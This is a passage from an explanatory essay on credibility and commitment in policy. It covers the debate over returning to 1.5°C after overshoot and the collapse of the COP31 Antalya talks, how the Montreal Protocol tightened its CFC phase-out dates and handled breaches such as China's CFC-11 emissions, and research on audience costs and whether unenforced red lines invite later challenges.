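People who defend the language of overshoot begin with a legal argument. Joeri Rogelj, a climate scientist at Imperial College London, and Lavanya Rajamani, an Oxford law professor, argued in *Science* in 2025 that passing 1.5°C does not release governments from pursuing that goal. The Paris Agreement has no provision ending the goal once the temperature exceeds it. On their view, a breach makes the duty more urgent, because governments must then keep the excess small and bring the temperature back down. Reisinger and colleagues find some support for this view in the treaty, which neither mentions overshoot nor rules it out. Meeting its aim of balancing greenhouse gas emissions with removals would slowly lower the temperature under the accounting rules governments later adopted. Reisinger and colleagues are unsure how many policymakers knew this.

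Another argument, a practical one, is that keeping 1.5°C as a level to return to at least gives governments a reason to stop at 1.7°C instead of 1.9°C. If they abandoned it, the obvious replacement would be 2°C, and they would have learned that a climate limit disappears once they miss it. After COP30, Imperial College London researcher Alaa Al Khourdajie said in the university's *COP30* that overshoot was probably "our only remaining chance for 1.5°C". Al Khourdajie worried that delay would make the overshoot needlessly deep and long, or mean giving up on returning to 1.5°C and accepting 2.3°C as permanent.

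Critics think the promise of a return makes delay easier to defend. Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters, two climate researchers, wrote in *Science* in 2016 that relying on future removal was "an unjust and high-stakes gamble". If the removal never happens, people will be living with the extra warming long after the politicians who counted on removal have left office. The agreement at Belém to "limit the magnitude and duration" of overshoot is similarly easy for governments to accept, because it sets no maximum temperature and no date, so none of them can be shown to have broken it. Salami tactics work best against a line like this, because 1.7°C, 1.75°C and 1.8°C can each pass for a limited overshoot.

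Even a successful return would not undo all the damage. *Overconfidence in climate overshoot* (Schleussner, Ganti and colleagues, 2024) compared a world that exceeds a warming level and comes back with one that never exceeds it, and found that they differ long afterwards. Seas keep rising for centuries in response to earlier heat, although they would end up lower if the temperature came down than if it stayed at its peak. But the possibility of cooling late in the century is little help to a town deciding today how high to build its sea wall.

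Schleussner and colleagues also found that the climate might respond more strongly to emissions than the central estimates suggest, in which case warming would go higher and might continue after emissions reached net zero. To guard against that, the world would need the capacity to remove several hundred billion tonnes of carbon dioxide beyond what it had planned. They doubted this was possible, given the cost and the demand for land, and concluded that nobody can be confident of reversing the warming on the expected timetable. Because large-scale removal could itself harm nature and the people who live on the land, Reisinger and colleagues don't assume that peaking at 1.7°C and returning to 1.5°C is better than staying at 1.7°C.

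Rogelj co-wrote both *Overconfidence in climate overshoot* and the argument for keeping the limit. One can consistently hold that governments must aim to return to 1.5°C and that they shouldn't count on succeeding. Both positions are reasons to cut emissions as fast as possible over the next decade.

Governments' plans look more like the critics' account. UNEP's overshoot scenario requires emissions to fall by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035, but the new national pledges would cut them by 11 to 15 per cent if countries fully carry them out. No summit has agreed on a maximum for the overshoot or on who would pay for carbon removal. Still, it would be unfair to blame the word "overshoot" for this, because emissions were also rising when officials still said the world could avoid passing 1.5°C.

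### The text that failed in Antalya

The next summit, COP31, opened in Antalya in November 2026, with Turkey presiding and Australia running the negotiations. Palau's president, Surangel Whipps Jr, told delegates that 1.5°C was not an abstract target. Blick's *Le monde se déchire sur la réponse au dépassement des 1,5°C* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report, describes a split over what to do once warming exceeds 1.5°C. Some countries wanted a commitment to return to that level "as soon as possible". Others were reluctant to keep the number at all, according to several sources, some of whom pointed to the Arab Group and the Like-Minded Developing Countries, a bloc of about 20 that includes Saudi Arabia and India.

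Oil wasn't the only reason for the reluctance. Jasper Inventor, who led Greenpeace's delegation, said some developing countries feared that a stronger reference to 1.5°C would oblige them to cut emissions further without the money to do it. Some unnamed governments also objected to "grey literature" (research published outside scientific journals), which other delegates took as an attack on the UN's scenarios for bringing the temperature down. Some officials who publicly supported 1.5°C said privately that returning to it was unrealistic, but they wanted to keep the goal because it pushes governments to cut emissions quickly. That is a reasonable use for a target, but a limit has little credibility if its supporters don't expect it to be met.

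The wording changed during the summit. The first draft of the main decision, on 16 November, had governments resolve to return warming to 1.5°C "as early as possible within this century", according to Carbon Brief's *First draft cover decision lands at COP31* (2026). It also proposed a work programme on how to do so and welcomed the court's opinion. The draft collected everyone's proposals, and the drafters stressed that it did not reflect consensus.

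Three days later, the overshoot paragraphs of UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026) no longer included the resolve to return to 1.5°C. They expressed "deep concern" that peak warming was projected to exceed 1.5°C, repeated the Belém wording about limiting the magnitude and duration of the overshoot, and proposed a single high-level discussion of the science. A UNFCCC draft from the early hours of 22 November added that warming was expected to exceed 1.5°C "in the next few years".

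*COP31* (Das, 2026) reports that the draft also backed carbon capture on the scale of billions of tonnes by 2035 but did not explicitly mention a move away from fossil fuels. Capturing carbon dioxide at a factory or power station mostly prevents new emissions. It doesn't lower the temperature unless the carbon originally came from the air, so this was not a plan for returning to 1.5°C.

Governments never adopted the decision, which its sponsors called the Antalya Pact. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours, and that it lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Ireland's climate minister, Darragh O'Brien, whose country held the EU presidency, refused to endorse a text that did "not even mention fossil fuels", according to The New Indian Express' *Climate deal collapses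 in chaotic end to COP31* (2026). A late proposal with a veiled reference to phasing out fossil fuels did not persuade the objectors.

Chatterjee and Kung (2026), writing for Third World Network in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU. They say that many developing countries were willing to accept the pact despite its weakness on finance, but that the EU insisted on a fossil fuel reference which more than 100 of them did not support. In both accounts, the dispute that led to the pact's collapse was mainly about fossil fuels.

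The island states had campaigned for 1.5°C for well over a decade, but several of them rejected a text whose drafts had reaffirmed it. The Marshall Islands' envoy, Kathy Jetnil-Kijiner, said that they would not compromise their future "to benefit fossil fuel interests". By then, they wanted a promise about coal, oil and gas more than another promise about temperature. The Belém decision therefore remains the most recent summit agreement on overshoot, and it sets neither a peak temperature nor a date for returning to 1.5°C.

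## Why the Montreal Protocol's phase-out dates moved earlier

Governments in Antalya could not agree on a sentence about fossil fuels, but 24 governments meeting in Montreal in September 1987 agreed on how much each country would cut its use of certain chemicals, and by when. The chemicals destroy ozone, a gas in the upper atmosphere that blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The best known were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which cooled refrigerators, propelled hairspray, blew bubbles into foam and cleaned circuit boards.

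The Montreal Protocol originally required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs. Within five years its members had agreed to a complete phase-out and then moved the date earlier. Most of the dates held, although growers kept using one pesticide for more than a decade after its end date, and factories in China secretly returned to a banned CFC.

### From half to zero

The Protocol limits each country's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. The table gives the limits for developed countries as shares of their 1986 consumption. The last column gives the total each schedule allowed from the start of 1993 to the end of 2005, measured in years of consumption at the 1986 rate.

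| Agreed | Limit on CFC consumption | Total allowed, 1993–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 80% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 | 8.25 years' worth |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 | 3.45 years' worth |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 | 1.5 years' worth |

Under the Copenhagen schedule, countries could use the full 1986 amount in 1993 and a quarter of it in each of the next two years, for a total of 1.5 times the 1986 amount. The original schedule would have allowed more than five times that total by the end of 2005, and half the 1986 amount every year after that.

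The 1987 text also allowed the parties to set aside the 50 per cent cut if two-thirds of those voting, together accounting for two-thirds of consumption, agreed to do so, as the version on the legal site Lawreader shows. They never did. In London they replaced the cut with a full phase-out, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed in 1990 in London at the Second Meeting* (1990) records that they also scheduled a review for 1992 "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule". The London schedule dropped the 20 per cent cut due in mid-1993 but added a much deeper one due 18 months after that.

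Developing countries that used little CFC per person got extra time. The parties also set dates for the chemicals that replaced CFCs. The first replacements, hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), still damage ozone, though less than CFCs do. Their successors, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), don't damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The parties added HFCs to the treaty in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016. The table combines dates from EPA's *International Treaties and Cooperation about the Protection of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* with the Kigali schedule in Birmpili (2018), in *Montreal Protocol at 30*.

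| Chemicals | Developed countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Zero by 1996 | Zero by 2010 |
| Halons (fire extinguishers) | Zero by 1994 | Zero by 2010 |
| Methyl bromide (pesticide) | Zero by 2005 | Zero by 2015 |
| HCFCs | Zero by 2020, with a small allowance for old equipment | Zero by 2030, with a similar allowance |
| HFCs | 85% cut by 2036 | 80% cut by 2045, or 85% by 2047 for a second group |

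In 2007, the parties moved the HCFC phase-out date for developing countries from 2040 to 2030. HFCs have no date for a complete phase-out because some uses still lack a good substitute. Megumi Seki, head of the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that services the treaty, gave asthma inhalers as an example in an interview with Mongabay.

### How a date moves

Every change to the Montreal Protocol's limits starts with an assessment. Article 6 requires the parties to review those limits at least every four years, using reports from expert panels. One panel covers the state of the ozone layer, and another covers the effects of ultraviolet light on people and nature. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel covers which substitutes work and what they cost. Many of its experts come from companies that make or use the chemicals. They have an interest in the panel's findings, but unlike most diplomats,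 they know whether a freezer can run on a substitute.

A party that wants an earlier phase-out date can propose an adjustment. The treaty text published by METI, Japan's industry ministry, requires the secretariat to circulate the proposal at least six months before the meeting. The parties must try for consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the developed ones. In place of those group majorities, the 1987 version required votes representing half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances, which let a few large users block a change.

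In practice the parties have never voted on anything, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), though they nearly had to that month over the membership of a committee. The rule allowing a vote probably matters anyway, because a government that holds out knows the others could go ahead without it.

An adjustment binds every party, even those that opposed it, and no parliament has to ratify it. It takes effect six months after official notice unless the parties choose another date. A government that dislikes the new date must meet it or leave the treaty. The parties agreed the London adjustments on 29 June 1990, and these came into force on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990).

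Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The London Amendment, adopted at the same meeting as those adjustments, came into force in August 1992, 17 months after they did. By July 2026, nearly ten years after the Kigali Amendment was adopted, 173 of the 198 parties had ratified it.

The adjustment procedure can also loosen a limit. The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments made at seven meetings. The latest, made in 2018, let developed countries keep using small amounts of HCFCs for a few purposes, such as servicing old fire-protection equipment.

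### Reasons to join and to own up

A country outside the treaty could have made cheap CFCs and sold them to everyone else. To prevent this, the 1987 text barred members from importing CFCs from non-members, starting in 1990, and later from exporting to them. A further ban covered products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. Each new member made staying out less profitable, because the countries still outside lost another customer.

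Trade limits alone did not bring in China and India, which expected to need many more refrigerators and wanted to know who would pay for switching to substitutes. In London the parties created the Multilateral Fund, which covers the extra cost for developing countries. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Birmpili, who then headed the Ozone Secretariat, puts contributions to the fund at more than $3.8 billion by 2018.

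The fund is now getting less new money. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which $335 million is left over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The technology panel had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion. The United States and Australia argued that the previous round had provided far more than those countries needed, and the unspent money supports their argument. But the fund must now pay for phasing out HCFCs and cutting HFCs at the same time.

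Countries report their own figures each year. If a country misses a limit, an Implementation Committee of ten governments helps it plan how to get back on schedule. In 1995, for example, Russia admitted that it could not end CFC production by 1996. The parties accepted a later timetable and restricted Russian exports, and donors paid to close the factories. Russia stopped production in December 2000, five years late.

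This is a lenient way to treat a missed deadline, but it gives governments less reason to hide a breach, because admitting one may get them help. American presidents had the opposite incentive when they certified that Pakistan had no bomb, because admitting a breach would have damaged their own policy.

The treaty allows penalties. In November 2025 the parties suspended North Korea's right to trade in HCFCs, the first time they had done this to any member. At the same meeting they failed to settle who would sit on the Implementation Committee, and they did not approve its members until July 2026.

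### Why the parties used it to tighten

In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. When governments signed the Protocol two years later, researchers still disagreed about the cause. A research aircraft was then flying into the hole from southern Chile, and its measurements showed ozone falling sharply where chlorine from CFCs was high. In March 1988 a panel led by NASA reported ozone losses over the populated north as well.

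The new findings also made the 1987 cut look much less adequate. CFCs last for decades in the atmosphere, and some for about a century, so even with emissions halved, they would have entered the air faster than they broke down, and their concentration would have kept rising. Scientists estimated that holding the main CFCs steady would require a cut of about 85 per cent.

Producers changed their position at about the same time. DuPont, an American company, made roughly a quarter of the world's CFCs. On 4 March 1988 its chairman wrote to three senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Twenty days later, after the NASA panel's report, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. It also had commercial reasons. The 1987 treaty had already capped the CFC business, and a company with a good research department could expect to do well selling substitutes. In March 1989 the European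 Community, which had resisted deep cuts in 1987, backed a full phase-out by 2000.

The substitutes then cost less than companies had expected, partly because many users found they didn't need another fluorocarbon. Electronics firms had used a CFC to wash circuit boards after soldering. Some switched to water, and others changed the soldering so that the boards no longer needed washing. Northern Telecom, a Canadian manufacturer, spent about $1 million on new equipment and saved about $4 million on solvent and waste disposal.

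Each deadline enlarged the market for substitutes, and the technology panel could tell the parties at later meetings that a faster schedule was practical. A scare in early 1992 also helped move the dates earlier. American scientists measured record levels of ozone-destroying chlorine over the Arctic and warned that a hole might open there. Within days, President George H. W. Bush promised to stop American CFC production by the end of 1995. No Arctic hole opened that winter, but the parties adopted the same date in Copenhagen in November.

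### Strawberries

Farmers inject methyl bromide into soil to kill pests before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. In 1997 the parties moved its phase-out date in developed countries from 2010 to 2005. They exempted "critical uses", where a grower had no technically and economically feasible alternative and losing the chemical would significantly disrupt a market.

The United States asked to use 39 per cent of its 1991 amount in 2005. The parties allowed 35 per cent, of which 30 per cent could be newly made or imported and the rest had to come from stockpiles. The limit for 2003 and 2004 had also been 30 per cent, so the United States did not have to cut new supply in the first year of its phase-out.

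This was a relaxation condition because the parties had written the exception into the schedule in advance, but the word "economically" made it generous. American growers competed with Mexican farms that could use methyl bromide until 2015, so almost any costlier alternative could look economically unfeasible. The governments asking for exemptions also supplied most of the evidence about costs.

The exemptions did shrink. Countries had to reapply for each year, and a committee of specialists reviewed every request and often recommended less than the country had requested. The exemption for American strawberry fields ended after 2016. The parties handled CFCs in asthma inhalers similarly, allowing them as an "essential" use until other inhalers had replaced them. Methyl bromide also has a separate exception, with no end date, for quarantine treatment of traded goods.

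### Foam factories

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues at NOAA, the US agency that monitors the oceans and atmosphere, reported in *Nature* that somebody seemed to be making CFC-11 again. Manufacturers had used it mainly to make insulating foam, and governments had reported almost no production since 2006.

Researchers can detect new emissions without finding a factory. Sunlight high in the atmosphere destroys CFC-11 at a fairly steady rate, so

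emissions = amount destroyed − fall in the total.

The atmosphere held about 5.5 million tonnes of CFC-11, and sunlight destroyed about 100,000 tonnes a year. Before 2012 the total fell by about 45,000 tonnes a year, so emissions must have been roughly 55,000 tonnes a year, mostly from old foam. After 2012 the total fell more slowly. Old foam should leak less over time, but Montzka's group calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter. Their measurements suggested that the increase came from eastern Asia.

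That July the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese foam companies had admitted to its investigators that they used CFC-11. The banned chemical was cheaper than the legal option, an HCFC, and became more tempting as China restricted the HCFC's supply to meet its next deadline.

In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues located much of the source. They used stations on the Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, which record spikes of pollution when the wind blows from the mainland. They traced the air backwards with weather models and found that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes more per year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. They could not locate the rest because large parts of the world have no suitable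 station nearby.

China inspected foam makers, closed illegal production sites and tightened its controls on the ingredients. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their earlier level. China faced no trade penalty.

The breach ended within about a year of its exposure, but scientists outside the compliance procedure had to find it because it did not appear in China's reported figures. The Chinese government had already accepted the ban and closed its legal factories, so it had little reason to defend the illegal ones. A government that had ordered the production would have been much harder to persuade to stop.

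The parties have not fixed the gap in monitoring. At their meeting in November 2026, they discussed new stations, particularly in the global South, but could not agree on arrangements for the host countries. They still can't explain why the air contains more HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, than governments' reports imply. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) has warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing.

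### The ozone layer in 2026

The parties have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, by the secretariat's count. The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly because the old chemicals are still in the air. The latest full assessment, from 2022, forecast that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The next assessment is due at the end of 2026.

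A single year's ozone hole is weak evidence about this trend. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades, according to WMO (2026), whereas the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes the larger hole to an unusually powerful polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, said the hole could have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

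The 2022 recovery dates may prove too early because the Protocol does not restrict ozone-depleting chemicals used as feedstock, the raw material for other products. This gap makes the line incomplete, in Altman's terms. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, explain that the parties left feedstock out because they assumed only 0.5 per cent of it escaped. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that feedstock emissions and space debris could together delay recovery by up to a decade. In November 2025, the parties postponed a decision on feedstock.

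### Was it an easy case?

People who doubt the Protocol's value as a precedent usually say that its problem was unusually easy. A few chemical companies made nearly all CFCs, so governments had few firms to regulate, and those firms could sell the replacements. In a 2007 comparison with the Kyoto climate treaty, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein adds that the cuts served the United States' own interest. By an official American estimate from the time, the 1987 cuts would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If it had made the cuts alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion. On this view, the treaty mostly recorded what the largest user wanted to do anyway.

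The estimate explains well why Washington pushed for a treaty, but not why China and India joined, which they did only after the others had offered to pay. The small number of producers is also a misleading guide to the work involved. Birmpili counts thousands of products in 240 sectors that used ozone-depleting substances, and most of them had to be redesigned.

Much of the dispute is about whether the substitutes were ready. Birmpili says that in the 1980s they were "either non-existent or considered too costly or unfeasible", and that the treaty gave industry the signal to invest. DuPont's history supports this. The company looked for substitutes in the 1970s, when regulation seemed likely. It stopped most of this work around 1980, as regulation came to seem less likely, because the candidates would have cost several times as much as CFCs and had few buyers. It resumed the search in 1986,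 while governments were negotiating international limits. The substitutes that looked ready in 1992 existed largely because governments had promised a market for them.

But a deadline can't guarantee that a substitute will be found. Seki, who has worked on ozone issues since 1988, told Mongabay that "if the alternatives didn't exist, then it wouldn't have worked". The treaty's record supports this. Using the same procedures, the same parties phased out CFC solvents quickly but allowed exemptions for years for methyl bromide, which was harder for growers to replace. Airlines still rely on stocks of halon 1301 to put out fires on aircraft, more than 30 years after developed countries stopped making it, and delegates were still discussing this in July 2026.

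The critics are therefore right that the Protocol addressed a relatively easy problem, but it became easier after governments set the first dates. In 1987 they did not know that a full phase-out would be affordable, so they agreed to a cut they thought industry could manage and arranged to review it later.

HFCs are a harder test, because cutting them does nothing for the ozone layer and the climate benefit is spread across the world. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first targets, and that world production and consumption peaked in 2023. These early results are encouraging, but the targets were mild. So far, most developing countries have only had to freeze their consumption, at a level that includes a generous allowance for the HCFCs they are giving up. In 2029 they must make a first cut of 10 per cent, and most developed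 countries must be down to 30 per cent of their starting level.

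## Whether an unenforced red line damages credibility

Russia stopped making CFCs five years late, and the Montreal Protocol survived. People usually expect more damage when a government lets an adversary cross its red line. They think adversaries will ignore its later threats and voters will punish its leader for backing down.

Survey experiments show that voters dislike empty threats, but researchers who study real crises have trouble finding leaders who suffered much for making one. Foreign governments do seem to notice when a country gives in, though mostly when the next dispute resembles the last.

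### The penalty at home

The theory of audience costs comes from a 1994 article by the political scientist James Fearon. In the lake example, Upton can't tell whether Lowford's mayor means to cut off its electricity. But if Lowford's voters would throw out a mayor who bluffed, a mayor who didn't mean it would probably keep quiet, so Upton has reason to believe the threat. Making the threat can also change what the mayor wants. A mayor who didn't care enough about the wells to cut the power last week may now prefer to cut it rather than face angry voters.

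According to *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011), Fearon concluded from this that democracies should tend to win crises, because their leaders answer to voters, which makes their threats easier to believe. But he also concluded that if both sides commit themselves before either has learned how determined the other is, they can end up at war.

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, provided the first direct evidence, from experiments inside opinion surveys. Americans read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version the president stayed out. In another the president threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing. The invasion succeeded either way, so the threat accounts for any difference in the president's ratings:

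audience cost = approval after staying out − approval after an empty threat

Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. The increase appeared under a wide range of conditions, and it was larger when the president had escalated further before backing down.

Later experiments made the penalty look easier to avoid. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in 2012 that it shrinks when the president explains that new information changed the decision. A president who doesn't enforce a red line can nearly always point to some new information, as Obama could with a Russian offer in September 2013.

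Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, questioned what the earlier experiments had measured. If 16 per cent of Lowford's voters turn against the mayor after an empty threat, nine of those 16 percentage points might come from voters who disliked the threat itself and would have disliked it just as much if the mayor had cut the power. Only the voters in the other seven points object to the inconsistency and so give the mayor a reason to carry out the threat. These figures are invented, but Kertzer and Brutger's experiment separated the two reactions, and its results suggest that the usual design overestimates how much people care about inconsistency. The balance also depends on the voters. Hawks worry that breaking a threat will damage the country's reputation, while doves worry at least as much about the damage from making threats.

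Voters care more about whether a leader seems competent than about how well the leader manages the nation's reputation, according to William Nomikos's summary of his research with Nicholas Sambanis, *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva, 2019). If so, backing down from a foolish threat may hurt a leader's standing with voters less than carrying it out.

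A president who has made a threat can't undo it and must choose between backing down and fighting. The standard formula doesn't compare those two options. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that Tomz did not compare the political damage from backing down with the political damage from war. They ran two large survey experiments that measured approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war.

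The more forceful response to a crossed red line can be the less popular one. Researchers gave 1,001 American adults a story in which North Korea kills 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops with chemical weapons. Beforehand, the president had either made no threat, warned of an "overwhelming and devastating" response, or explicitly threatened to use nuclear weapons. When the president then retaliated without nuclear weapons, the vague warning did not lower approval compared with no threat, while the explicit one lowered it significantly. Among people who had read the vague warning, a nuclear strike was less popular than non-nuclear retaliation. The president in this story always retaliated, so the result doesn't show how people would judge a president who did nothing.

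### Searching real crises

Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945, including Suez, the Iran hostage crisis and the Sino-Indian war, and found "hardly any". One reason is that leaders seldom commit themselves clearly enough for anyone to show that they backed down. An earlier study of twentieth-century crises found no threat that created a commitment its maker did not already have. Leaders preferred to warn of unspecified "grave consequences".

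Leaders also had many ways to back down without admitting it. They could argue that the threat had never covered what the opponent did, as the Biden White House later did over Rafah. Or they could claim that a minor response fulfilled the threat, as Obama arguably did by sending small arms to Syrian rebels in June 2013.

The public also cared more about the policy than about consistency. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. The few leaders who were punished faced publics that had wanted a hard line before the threat, and it is difficult to say whether such a public objects to the unfulfilled threat or to the soft policy.

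Albert Wolf, writing for the Modern War Institute, offers a counterexample. In 2006 the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, said that Israel would fight until the Lebanese militia Hezbollah had released two captured soldiers, disarmed and left southern Lebanon. Olmert did not achieve this, and the Israeli public overwhelmingly disapproved. He stayed in office by bringing more parties into his coalition, but was a lame duck after the war. The case is suggestive, but Israelis might have been nearly as angry after such a disappointing war if Olmert had promised nothing. Wolf also notes that the public largely approved of Obama's retreat over Syria, and that in 1938 the British and French publics welcomed the Munich agreement, which abandoned Czechoslovakia to avoid a war.

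Audience costs are very hard to measure from history because leaders who expect a heavy penalty for bluffing tend not to bluff. Suppose ten mayors are tempted to make an empty threat. Five would lose 20 points of approval if caught and the other five would lose 2. The first five keep quiet and the others bluff. A researcher who studies the bluffs will find an average penalty of 2 points, although the average across all ten mayors is 11. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (Crisman‐Cox and Gibilisco, 2018) reports that this difficulty has led some researchers to call audience costs the "dark matter" of political science. Crisman‐Cox and Gibilisco instead inferred the costs for 125 countries from a mathematical model of how leaders behave in disputes. This method doesn't rely on visible punishments, but its estimates depend on the model being accurate.

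So Snyder and Borghard's failure to find the penalty doesn't prove that it is small. But their point about vague threats still holds, because a leader who leaves room to back down has less to fear from voters, whatever they think about consistency. Obama's threat of "enormous consequences" was vague enough to leave him plenty of room to do so.

### What other governments conclude

The older view of reputation, associated with Schelling, was that a government's commitments are connected, so giving way in Asia would encourage a challenge in Europe. From the 1990s several scholars searched the records for evidence of this and found little. Ted Hopf reported that Soviet leaders did not use American behaviour in minor regions to predict what Washington would do in Europe or East Asia. Daryl Press studied the crises of the 1930s and the Cold War, and found that Nazi leaders and American officials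 predicted an opponent's behaviour from its military power and how much it had at stake. He found no sign that they used its record of backing down. Jonathan Mercer's psychological explanation was that a government attributes an adversary's retreat to circumstances and so does not expect another one.

*Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2015) argues that these scholars looked for evidence in the wrong place. By the time a crisis starts, officials have already used an opponent's past to judge what it cares about, so they discuss its interests without mentioning the events that shaped their view. Argentina's foreign minister in 1982 had noticed that Britain made deals over Suez and Rhodesia instead of relying on force, and the junta concluded that Britain would not fight for the Falkland Islands. Argentine officials said so before the invasion. In the records of the crisis that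 followed, they insisted that Britain did not value the islands enough, but did not mention Suez.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo therefore counted how often countries faced new challenges, using a list of 2,332 military disputes from 1816 to 2001. They scored a country as having a bad reputation if it had yielded without using force, and lowered that score to zero over ten years. They also controlled for differences in power, distance, alliances and the number of disputes a country gets into. The table compares a country that yielded the year before with one that had not yielded in the past decade.

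| What the country yielded in | New challenge counted | Chance of the challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Any dispute | From any country | More than twice as high |
| Any dispute | Only from countries it had not yielded to | About 60% higher |
| A dispute over territory | Over territory | More than 15 times as high |
| A dispute over something else | Over territory | Much smaller rise, not statistically significant |

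The effect persisted after a change of leader. A country with no military victory in the past ten years was also 50 per cent more likely to face a challenge than one that had won the year before.

This is good evidence that backing down invites further challenges, but it doesn't quite answer the question about red lines. Yielding here means giving an opponent what it wants, so the count may not include a government that declares a limit, sees someone cross it and does nothing, which is a less open concession. Some countries may also yield because they obviously care little about the issue, and would have been challenged again even if they had stood firm the first time. And since any one country rarely challenges another in a given year, doubling the chance still leaves it low.

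Experiments can deal with the second of these problems, because the researcher decides at random which country has backed down before. In *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?*, Joshua Kertzer, Jonathan Renshon and Keren Yarhi-Milo showed Americans pairs of imaginary countries in a dispute and asked which was more likely to stand firm. Past behaviour, military strength, the stakes and signals such as moving troops all affected the answers. Respondents also thought democracies less resolute than autocracies, as did a smaller group of political decision-makers, which is the reverse of what Fearon's theory requires. Past behaviour also mattered in laboratory games played for money, where players who had seen a defender back down were significantly more likely to challenge it.

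In *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler (2020) argue that recent books have moved the field towards agreement that reputation matters, but that nobody can yet fully explain how observers form their judgements.

A threat can fail even when its target fully believes it. Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, replying to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo in War on the Rocks, gives the example of Saddam Hussein, who believed before the 2003 invasion of Iraq that the United States would attack, and resisted anyway. A government that fights mainly to keep its reputation may therefore find that the reputation does not make its next threat succeed.

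### Eleven red lines in the Cuban Missile Crisis

Dan Altman used declassified records to trace eleven red lines through the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis. His study focuses on the days after a violation, a period that the counts of later disputes leave out.

Altman found that a violation opens a "window of credibility". The violator has given the declarer a reason to retaliate and does not yet know whether it will, so the threat is briefly more frightening than it was before the violation. The declarer can then offer not to retaliate in return for a concession. If the declarer waits, the violator starts to relax and the offer loses its value.

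In September 1962, President John F. Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. The Soviets put them there anyway. Kennedy blockaded the island rather than bomb the missiles, and within a week of learning about them he demanded their removal. Nikita Khrushchev agreed six days later. The United States promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey, so fear of retaliation was only part of why Khrushchev agreed. Kennedy had also warned in September against Soviet combat forces in Cuba. The Soviets sent some 41,000 troops and eventually withdrew most of them, more because of Moscow's souring relations with Fidel Castro than because of American threats.

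Altman also found that governments often made the demand clear and left the consequence vague, as Kennedy did over the missiles. The other side then knows what to avoid, and the government can choose its response later. The survey about North Korea suggests that a vague consequence does little political harm at home. People in a follow-up survey thought nuclear use about equally likely after the vague warning and the explicit one, so vagueness need not make a threat sound empty. Threats of economic sanctions show a similar pattern. Of those made between 1971 and 2000, 74 per cent were specific about the demand and only 47 per cent about the penalty, and those with specific demands succeeded more often.

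Obama's first warning to Syria was vague about both. But the weeks between the Ghouta attack and the disarmament deal, when American strikes seemed close, look very much like a window of credibility. The small sarin attacks that spring probably created shorter ones, which the administration spent gathering proof.

### Did Syria invite later aggression?

In March 2014, after Russian forces had seized Crimea, Senator John McCain blamed the crisis in Ukraine on Obama's "feckless" foreign policy. Critics have since made the same connection many times, usually citing the red line as their main evidence.

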